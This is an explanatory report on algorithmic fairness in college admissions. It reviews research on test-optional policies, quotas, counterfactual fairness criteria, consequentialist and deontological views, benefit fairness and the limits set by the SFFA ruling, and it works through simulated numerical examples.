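Some able students never take the test, so they cannot apply to a college that requires it. In *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access*, Garg, Li and Monachou (2026) ask when a college should drop the requirement. In their model, two groups have the same distribution of skill, and the college estimates each applicant's skill from several noisy pieces of information, such as grades, letters and a test score. The college knows how each piece is biased against each group and corrects for that bias, but it cannot correct for noise. When information about a group is poor, the college's estimates for its members stay close to the average, so few of them look exceptional.

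In an example with invented numbers, skill has a standard deviation of 1, and the college admits anyone whose estimated skill is at least 1 above average. Precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the noise, measures how informative the college's evidence about an applicant is. Without the test, this evidence has a precision of 3 for the privileged group and 1 for the disadvantaged group, and the college admits 12.4% of the first and 7.9% of the second. A test with a precision of 2 for everyone raises these figures to 13.7% and 12.4% if everybody takes it. But requiring the test lowers the number admitted from the disadvantaged group if fewer than about 63% of that group can take it.

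Garg and colleagues prove that such a threshold exists in general. They also prove that if everyone can take the test, dropping it always lowers the average skill of the students admitted from both groups.

In the next simulations, students decide whether to take the test. A student takes it if the value of a place, multiplied by her chance of getting in, exceeds the cost of the test. If a place is worth five times the cost, she needs a chance of more than 20%. She judges her chance from her grades and other information, so each group has a level above which everyone takes the test. If the college raises its admission threshold by one point, that level also rises by one point.

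Suppose there are two colleges, and students prefer the one that requires a test. A middling student who is sure of a place at the other college may skip the test, while a weaker student takes it because it is her only chance of admission. The preferred college can then end up with the less able class.

Garg and colleagues based their numbers on records of students who enrolled at the University of Texas at Austin between 1992 and 1997. They measured skill by grades after the first year and divided students by the economic privilege of their high schools. Class rank predicted these grades better for students from richer schools, while the test predicted them slightly better for students from poorer schools. Nearly everyone in the data had taken a test, so the researchers had to assume the barriers to testing. In their simulation, all students from richer schools take the test, and 40% of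 those from poorer schools do. The 40% is based on California, where students from the poorest two fifths of families are 38% as likely to take the SAT as those from the richest two fifths.

The simulated college has 10,000 applicants, half from each group, and 1,000 places. Each cell shows the result with the test, then without it.

| What else the college sees | Who takes the test at poorer schools | Average grade of admitted students | Share from poorer schools |
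|---|---|---|---|
| Class rank | Those with the best prospects | 3.42, 3.33 | 40.8%, 35.7% |
| Class rank | A random 40% | 3.38, 3.33 | 23.7%, 35.7% |
| First-year college grades | Those with the best prospects | 3.76, 3.74 | 52.5%, 52.4% |
| First-year college grades | A random 40% | 3.66, 3.74 | 29.4%, 52.4% |

Dropping the test makes the class weaker and less diverse when the college has only class rank to rely on and students choose sensibly. It makes the class stronger and more diverse when the college has good information from other sources and barriers affect students at random. The same 40% of students take the test in every case, so the results depend heavily on why the other 60% don't. The results that favour testing assume that students judge their own chances accurately, but a student whose school rarely sends anyone to a selective college may well underestimate hers.

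### Competition and regional quotas

Bentley, Sen and Ziani (2026), in *The Impact of Competition on Outcomes of Score-Based College Admissions*, keep ability fixed and let students choose between colleges. In their model, students with two offers prefer the more selective college for its prestige. A small change in what the test measures, or in what a college values, can change which of two colleges is more selective. Students with both offers then switch, which abruptly improves the weaker college's class. A college may also gain students by raising its admission standard. Moving a cut-off slightly affects only a few applicants in the 2022 pool, where everyone accepts an offer, but could change much of the class if the college had a close competitor.

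In *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, Tang, London and colleagues (2026) examine a quota for a minority group that lives mostly in a poor region. In their model, preparation depends on region, not group. The quota leaves fewer places for everyone else, including applicants who went to the same poor schools as the minority applicants.

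Their theorem compares two ratios. The first is the minority's admission rate under the quota divided by everyone else's. The second is the share of high scorers in the rich region divided by the share in the poor region, using the cutoff for a high score that makes this ratio largest. If the first ratio is larger, applicants from the poor region who are outside the minority face a stricter requirement than minority applicants from the rich region. For example, a quota that admits minority applicants at twice the rate of everyone else has this effect if high scorers are one and a half times as common in the rich region.

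Reducing the inequality between regions therefore makes the effect more likely. Tang and colleagues call this a paradox, but as the regions become alike, coming from the poor one is less of a disadvantage, which leaves the ordinary effect of a quota on people outside the group.

The same difficulty exists in the 2022 pool. About 16% of the other group had less educational opportunity than the average member of the target group. If a college sets cut-offs of 50 for the target group and 59 for the other group, it rejects such an applicant who scores 55 but admits a target-group applicant who has the same score and had more opportunity. To avoid this, the college would need information about each applicant's educational opportunity.

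### Counterfactual scores that depend on the rule

If applicants respond to the admissions rule, as they do in these models, the score an applicant would have had in another group depends on the rule the college is trying to judge. This consequence for the causal criteria does not appear in the papers that present the models.

An invented example shows how this can mislead a college. A coaching course adds 10 points to anyone's score. Nobody in the target group can afford it, but everyone in the other group can. Applicants know what they would score without the course and take it only if it would get them in. The college currently admits everyone who scores at least 60 and is considering expanding by lowering the cut-off to 45.

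| Target-group applicant's score | Her score in the other group if the cut-off is 60 | Her score in the other group if the cut-off is 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 42 | 52 |
| 47 | 47 | 47 |
| 52 | 62 | 52 |
| 62 | 62 | 62 |

If the college tests the new rule with counterfactual scores calculated under the current rule (middle column), it will fail to detect that the new rule is unfair. According to those scores, the applicant with a 42 would fail in either group and the other three would pass in either group. At every other score, too, the result is the same in both groups, so the new rule seems to satisfy counterfactual fairness exactly. But once the cut-off falls to 45, the applicant with a 42 would have taken the course if she had belonged to the other group, and would have got in with a 52. The new rule is unfair in the same way to everyone in the target group who scores from 35 up to 45.

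The decision an applicant would have received in group a′ becomes d(a′, T(a′, d)) instead of d(a′, T(a′)), where T(a′, d) is the score she would have had in that group under rule d. This also complicates the search for the best fair rule. The linear program described earlier multiplies unknown admission probabilities by known chances of moving from one score to another. If those chances depend on the rule, they are unknown too, and the problem is no longer linear.

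Retakes widen the score gap and make counterfactual scores uncertain, even if nobody changes how much they study. Suppose everyone in the other group of the 2022 pool takes the test twice and submits the better score, while everyone in the target group takes it once. The gap in average scores grows from 9 points to about 13. Rosa, who scored 58.4, would have scored 68.7 in the other group with the same luck. But she would also have taken the test a second time, with a 34% chance of better luck, so her final score would have averaged about 70.3. It is impossible to tell from her actual result how that second sitting would have gone.

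This uncertainty removes the exception for constant shifts. In the pool without the product term, that exception made cut-offs eight points apart fair. With a second sitting, however, belonging to the other group adds eight points or more, depending on luck, so only a lottery satisfies exact counterfactual fairness.

The criteria based on potential outcomes have a similar problem if studying for the test also prepares students for college. Y(1) then depends on the admission rule, because the same applicant might study hard and graduate under a cut-off but study less and drop out under a lottery. A comparison "among would-be graduates" would cover different people under different rules. The earlier estimate that a lottery produces about 30,800 graduates would also be too high. If preparation only raises test scores, as in Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues' simulation, studying less under a lottery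 would not reduce the number of graduates and would save families money.

The counterfactual can still have a definite value. Garg and colleagues prove that with one college that requires the test, there is exactly one equilibrium, a combination of admission bar and test-taking decisions in which nobody wants to change their decision. In a large pool, moving a single applicant to another group would not affect the bar, so her counterfactual is what she would have done in the other group at the same bar. Larger changes are harder to handle. Tang and colleagues object that causal fairness models usually assume that changing one person leaves everyone else as they were, whereas a change in family incomes can alter a whole neighbourhood and its schools.

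A college that wanted to apply a causal criterion would therefore need to know how applicants respond to rules it has not yet tried. It could not learn this from records collected under a single rule. It would need records from before and after a rule change, or assumptions about costs like those of Ling and colleagues, whose results can depend largely on how they treat a $60 fee.

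## Choosing a criterion: principles, consequences and alternatives

Nilforoshan and colleagues judge each fairness criterion by how many students graduate and how many come from the target group. Their objection therefore persuades only people who think a fair rule is one with good results. Others hold that a college can be obliged to be fair even when the results are worse. Several researchers have also proposed measures that differ from all five criteria.

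### Judging a rule by its results

Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, describe consequentialism as the position that, roughly, outcomes are all that matter. The best action a is the one that maximizes

E[v(c) | a]

where c is everything that follows from the action and v(c) is its value. Nilforoshan and colleagues set v to the number of graduates plus λ for each target-group student.

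Corbett-Davies and colleagues recommend designing an algorithm as one would any other policy. A college following this advice would state its goals, estimate how admission affects each type of applicant, and choose the rule with the best expected results, all of which it could do without a fairness criterion.

*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example in which a fairness constraint harms every group. Patients benefit from a diabetes test if their risk is above 1.5%. A model that uses age and body mass index but not race puts one hypothetical Asian patient's risk at 1.15%, so she doesn't get the test. But close to 2% of Asian patients with that estimate have diabetes. Leaving out race causes nearly 14% of Asian patients to miss a worthwhile test and about 9% of White patients to take one that does them more harm than good. There are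 enough tests for everyone, so no group gains from these errors.

College places are scarce, so admissions resemble an example from Chohlas-Wood and colleagues in which a limited budget pays for free rides to court. In a simulated city, 5,000 Black and 5,000 White residents have court dates, and the Black residents live farther from the courthouse on average, so their rides cost more. With a budget of $10,000, the allocation that gets the most people to court produces 730 extra appearances and gives about 30% of the rides to Black residents. Giving them half the rides produces 710 extra appearances. The researchers say the choice depends on how much racial balance is worth, so neither allocation is the correct one.

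On this view, fairness criteria can still serve as warning signs. Speech recognition systems made twice as many errors for Black speakers as for White ones, and there was no reason to expect Black speakers to be harder to transcribe. The gap probably came from a shortage of recordings of Black speakers. Unequal error rates in admissions are weaker evidence of a fault, because the groups differ in preparation.

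Choosing v is the difficult part. Card and Smith conclude that no way of valuing outcomes is acceptable to everyone and that the choice is "inherently contested and political". Consequentialism requires a college to state its trade-offs openly, but it doesn't determine what λ should be or whether to count degrees that rejected applicants earn elsewhere. Counting those degrees can reverse the ranking of rules.

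### Fairness as an end in itself

Deontology holds that some actions are forbidden or required whatever their results. Card and Smith express this mathematically as a constraint on the set of allowed actions. A fairness criterion is also a constraint in the linear program that finds the best admissions rule. Someone who accepts the criterion as a duty will not be surprised that it leads to worse results, since any constraint that rules out the best action does.

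A ban on discrimination is the clearest example of a rule defended on principle rather than by its consequences. A landlord who turns away tenants of one race does wrong, even if a study shows that this left people better housed on average. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues accept that fairness criteria can be defended in this way. Someone might oppose using race in diabetes scores, for instance, because they think it is inherently wrong to base a decision about a person on a group she cannot leave. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues ask only that people who take this position acknowledge its downsides.

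The word "dominated" reflects the preferences of people judging the whole class, which applicants may not share. If a college replaces a lottery with cut-offs that admit half of each group, nearly 8,000 more of its students graduate. But a target-group applicant who scores 45 goes from an even chance of a place to no chance, and she could fairly object that other people's degrees don't compensate her.

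This defence works better for some criteria than for others. Card and Smith note that deontological theories have trouble justifying the particular constraints they impose. Counterfactual fairness rests on an obvious principle, that nobody should lose a place because of her group. So does counterfactual equalized odds, whose principle is that people equally able to graduate should have equal chances of admission.

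Because of infra-marginality, whether an admissions rule satisfies counterfactual equalized odds depends on who applies. A few more outstanding applicants from one group could make the college violate the criterion, even if it treated every application exactly as before. It would be strange for a college's duty to one applicant to depend on how many outstanding people also applied. Counterfactual predictive parity is even harder to defend as a duty, because in the simulated pool it requires a higher bar for the group that had fewer opportunities.

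### Predicting outcomes as they are

Silva criticizes the usual objective of admitting applicants by their predicted chance of graduating. Graduation depends on preparation, which depends on opportunity, so a college that selects this way treats the effects of bad schooling as fixed, an attitude he calls fatalist.

Silva gives the example of a business owner who applies for a loan and faces prejudice in the community where she will trade. The prejudice raises her risk of default, so a bank with accurate predictions turns her down. Silva argues that a higher risk does not make failure certain, and that government or charity funds, or tax incentives for the bank, could reduce what she stands to lose. In his view, simply predicting an outcome that prejudice has helped to produce can be a "perversion" of what machine learning is for.

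A consequentialist can accept much of this. If public funds would make a loan worthwhile, lending with those funds is one of the options to compare, and the consequentialist can use λ to give credit for disadvantage. Silva warns that choosing how far to lower the standard for disadvantaged applicants is not simple and may cause dispute, and he says that counterfactual fairness at least offers a constructive method. But his own work shows that a counterfactual score depends on a correlation that no experiment can reveal, so his method doesn't avoid dispute either.

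### Comparison with a world without the college

Enouen and colleagues hold an algorithm responsible only for the unfairness that its own decisions create. Their "no worse off" measure compares a rule B with a benchmark rule A:

NWO(B, A) = min{OF(B) / OF(A), 100%}

Outcome fairness (OF) is the lower of the two groups' average outcomes divided by the higher, so 100% means the averages are equal. The benchmark can be any rule that people trust, or a world in which the college admits nobody.

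The printed formula averages outcomes only over the people a rule selects, so it is undefined when the college admits nobody. The measure as described in words compares each group's graduation rate with and without the college, which avoids this problem. The simulated pool's baseline rates of 41% and 59% make OF(A) about 70%. With a single cut-off of 56, the rates are about 44% and 63%, so OF(B) is about 69% and the rule scores 99%.

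Enouen and colleagues applied the measure to rejected applicants in the same simulation and found that a range of efficient rules achieve a perfect score. This is an advantage over the five criteria because a college can choose how much diversity it wants. However, the result depends heavily on whose outcomes count. The scores in this table are derived from the simulation's equations, and both columns use the graduation rates without the college as the benchmark.

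| Rule | Score among all applicants | Score among rejected applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Single cut-off of 56 | 99% | 100% |
| Two cut-offs that admit half of each group | 100% | about 87% |
| Lottery | 100% | 100% |

Admitting more of the target group raises that group's overall graduation rate, but it also removes strong applicants from the group's rejected pool, which lowers the graduation rate of those who remain. None of them is worse off than if the college didn't exist. Judging a college by the graduation rate of the applicants it rejects therefore penalizes it for finding good target-group applicants.

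The name is also misleading for the score among all applicants. An offer never stops anyone in this pool from graduating, so every rule leaves both groups at least as well off as they would be without college. The single cut-off scores below 100% only because the other group gains proportionally more.

Enouen and colleagues themselves warn that the people who apply to one college may not represent all college applicants, and that graduation may be too crude a measure of who is worse off. They add that a group average guarantees nothing to any individual and can hide discrimination within the group. They also concede that the world without the college may itself be unfair. Silva's objection applies here too, since the existing gap between 41% and 59% counts as acceptable under this measure.

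### Unfairness in the objective

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters (2026), in *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them*, argue that unfairness may come from what the decision maker is trying to maximize. Suppose a hospital hires medical staff by predicting their performance reviews after a year, and colleagues mark down members of one group. An accurate prediction will reproduce the colleagues' bias. Jørgensen et al. propose correcting the objective and then choosing the best rule for it, with no further fairness constraint.

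Their test for an unfair objective begins with a choice of "essential features". These are facts that would be legitimate to use even if they were strongly correlated with group. The objective U is unfair if knowing someone's group would still be useful once the essential features F were known:

max E[U] using F and group > max E[U] using F alone

Jørgensen and colleagues simulated admissions to a mathematics department. In their model, which differs from the 2022 study's, a committee admits half of 100,000 applicants and sees each applicant's group, test score and résumé score. If graduation is the essential feature, the objective of counting graduates passes the fairness test. But without résumés, that objective would lead the committee to require higher test scores from the minority, which Jørgensen and colleagues consider intuitively unfair. They therefore made the test score the essential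 feature. The objective then passes only if it subtracts 0.07 of a graduate for each majority student admitted.

| | Original objective | Corrected objective |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 25,670 | 25,573 |
| Minority students admitted | 11,057 | 13,114 |
| Minority graduates | 5,067 | 5,461 |

The correction reduces the total number of graduates by 97 but increases the number of minority graduates by 394. It also adds 2,057 minority students, so fewer than one in five of the additional students graduates. Whether the correction helps these students depends a good deal on what happens to those who drop out.

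Jørgensen and colleagues present the method as a principled way to set the bonus that Nilforoshan and colleagues left open. Applied to the 2022 pool, it gives very different bonuses depending on which feature is treated as essential. The following values are this report's own calculations.

| Essential feature | λ | Share of target group admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Academic preparation | 0 | 27% |
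| Test score | 0.04 | 31% |
| The personal part of preparation, U_M | about 0.2 | just under half |

If the committee knew an applicant's preparation, knowing her group would not help it predict whether she would graduate, so no bonus is needed. If the test score is the essential feature, λ must have a value for which a single cut-off is the best rule. In the last row, applicants get credit only for preparation that their opportunities do not explain. Applicants with average U_M have about a 50% chance of graduating if they come from the target group and about 70% otherwise, and a bonus of 0.2 cancels that difference.

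The method replaces an argument about λ with one about what applicants deserve credit for. The new argument is probably easier, since most people have views on whether applicants should be held responsible for the quality of their schools. It is still an ethical argument, and Jørgensen and colleagues say that human intuition is their final test of any definition of fairness.

### Fairness of the benefit

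Plecko and Bareinboim start from what the decision does for each person. The benefit of admitting an applicant with record x is

Δ(x) = Pr(Y(1) = 1 | x) − Pr(Y(0) = 1 | x)

Benefit fairness, which gives people with the same estimated benefit the same chance of a place, provably never conflicts with achieving the best total outcome. Selecting people in order of estimated benefit until the places run out, and giving equal odds to anyone tied for the last places, satisfies both.

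The groups may still benefit unequally. In the surgery example, illness severity w runs from 0 to 1, and an operation raises the chance of surviving two years by w/3. Because the men tend to be more severely ill, operating on everyone with a severity above ½ means operating on 75% of the men and 25% of the women.

The doctors then learn that this is because women have regular screening and so are diagnosed earlier. If the doctors consider the resulting gap in surgery rates unfair, they can calculate the benefit each woman would have had with the men's pattern of severity, and rank patients by that number. This method, which Plecko and Bareinboim call causal benefit fairness, makes the surgery rates equal.

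Their equations also imply a loss of life, which they do not calculate. Among 1,000 patients, choosing 500 for surgery by actual benefit saves about 125 lives, while operating on half of each sex saves about 116. Losing about nine lives to offset the advantage of an early diagnosis is hard to justify. The adjustment makes more sense when people benefit less because of past injustice, as when poor schooling leaves students unable to benefit from a good college.

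That problem hardly arises in the 2022 pool, where for about 9% of applicants in each group, admission determines whether they get a degree. But ranking applicants by benefit would lead the college to turn away the best prepared, because nearly all of them would graduate even if rejected.

### Fair treatment and fair outcomes together

A training programme may admit two groups at equal rates and still serve one of them badly, for example because that group's members have no transport or must care for relatives. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore aims for both fair treatment and fair outcomes. In the simpler version of its method, treatment is fair if applicants with the same score are equally likely to be admitted whatever their group, and outcomes are fair if they are equally likely to succeed.

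They prove that at most one rule can achieve both, and the reason takes only a line of algebra. At a given score, let p be the chance of admission, g₁ the difference between the groups' success rates if admitted, and g₀ the difference if rejected. Fair treatment gives both groups the same p, so fair outcomes require

p·g₁ + (1 − p)·g₀ = 0

Unless both differences are zero, this allows at most one value of p. It has a solution between 0 and 1 only if the differences have opposite signs or one of them is zero, so the same group must not be more likely to graduate both when admitted and when rejected. In the 2022 pool, target-group applicants who score 60 are less likely to graduate than other applicants with that score, whether or not they get in, so no rule can satisfy both requirements at that score.

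In such cases, Bian and colleagues find the rules that cannot reduce one kind of unfairness without increasing the other, then choose the one with the best results. They report less unfairness of both kinds, with a modest loss of revenue, in data on Belgian car insurance and on training for entrepreneurs.

This order of steps gives fairness priority over results. Among rules that ignore group, for example, the first step keeps only those that leave the smallest gap in outcomes. It would exclude a rule that left a slightly larger gap, even if that rule produced thousands more graduates.

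### What people say they prefer

If the right balance is a political choice, people's opinions about it are relevant. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues put the court-ride problem to a sample of 144 Americans that matched the census in sex, age and ethnicity. Only 19% chose the allocation that would get the most people to court. The most popular choice was to give Black residents half the rides, and the average share chosen for them was 55%.

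Most respondents were willing to give up some total benefit for a different racial balance, which suggests that they would not set λ at zero. The survey can't show why, because someone who chose equal shares may regard equality as a duty or may value a balanced result. The survey also asked respondents to trade attendance against balance, so it didn't test whether they would keep a fairness criterion that made both worse.

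Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people, most with some technical background, about software that detects cancer in patients of two races. When models trained separately on each race were equally accurate, participants preferred a final system with equal accuracy. When the separate models' accuracies differed by ten percentage points, participants gave the highest average rating to a system that kept the gap. For example, they tended to rate accuracies of 88% and 78% as fairer than 83% for both races.

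Participants also tended to rate the unequal system above one that was 88% accurate for both races, though the statistical evidence was weaker. The equal system would have helped one race without making the other worse off, so people who cared simply about results or equality would favour it. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants used the original gap as a reference point. The preference for keeping the gap was less clear when the race with the more accurate model also had more training data, so the cause of a gap seems to affect whether people accept it.

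The study is less informative about admissions than about medicine, because giving one applicant a college place denies it to another, while diagnosing one patient more accurately takes nothing from other patients.

### The limit set by American law

An American college that settled all these questions would still have to contend with *SFFA v. Harvard*, the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against explicit consideration of race. Setting separate cut-offs by race clearly counts as such consideration, since two applicants with the same score can receive different decisions solely because of their race.

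If the simulation's groups are racial, the ruling forbids most of the admission rules that the researchers recommend or compare. A college could not use cut-offs of 50 and 59 to admit half of each group, or add a bonus of λ for target-group applicants. It could not use the cut-offs that come closest to counterfactual equalized odds, or those that satisfy counterfactual fairness when every score shifts by the same amount. It also could not use the rule that produces the most graduates, because that rule sets a higher cut-off for the target group.

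If the law requires racial neutrality, a college that knows only race and test score must base its decisions on the score alone. The only efficient rule that does so is a single cut-off of 56, which admits 31% of the target group, so the college can no longer choose how much diversity to aim for. In effect, the law treats racial neutrality as a deontological constraint. Racial cut-offs would remain unlawful even if they were shown to produce both more graduates and more diversity than some race-neutral rule.

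Colleges may still consider economic or geographic diversity, as Corbett-Davies and colleagues note, so separate cut-offs by family income or region don't conflict with the ruling in the same way.

A college could also try to measure educational opportunity directly, which the simulated committee cannot do. In the simulation, group affects scores and graduation only through opportunity, so a bonus for applicants who had little opportunity would go disproportionately to the target group even if the college did not consider race. The bonus would also go to the 16% of the other group who had less opportunity than the average target-group applicant, but not to target-group applicants who went to excellent schools.
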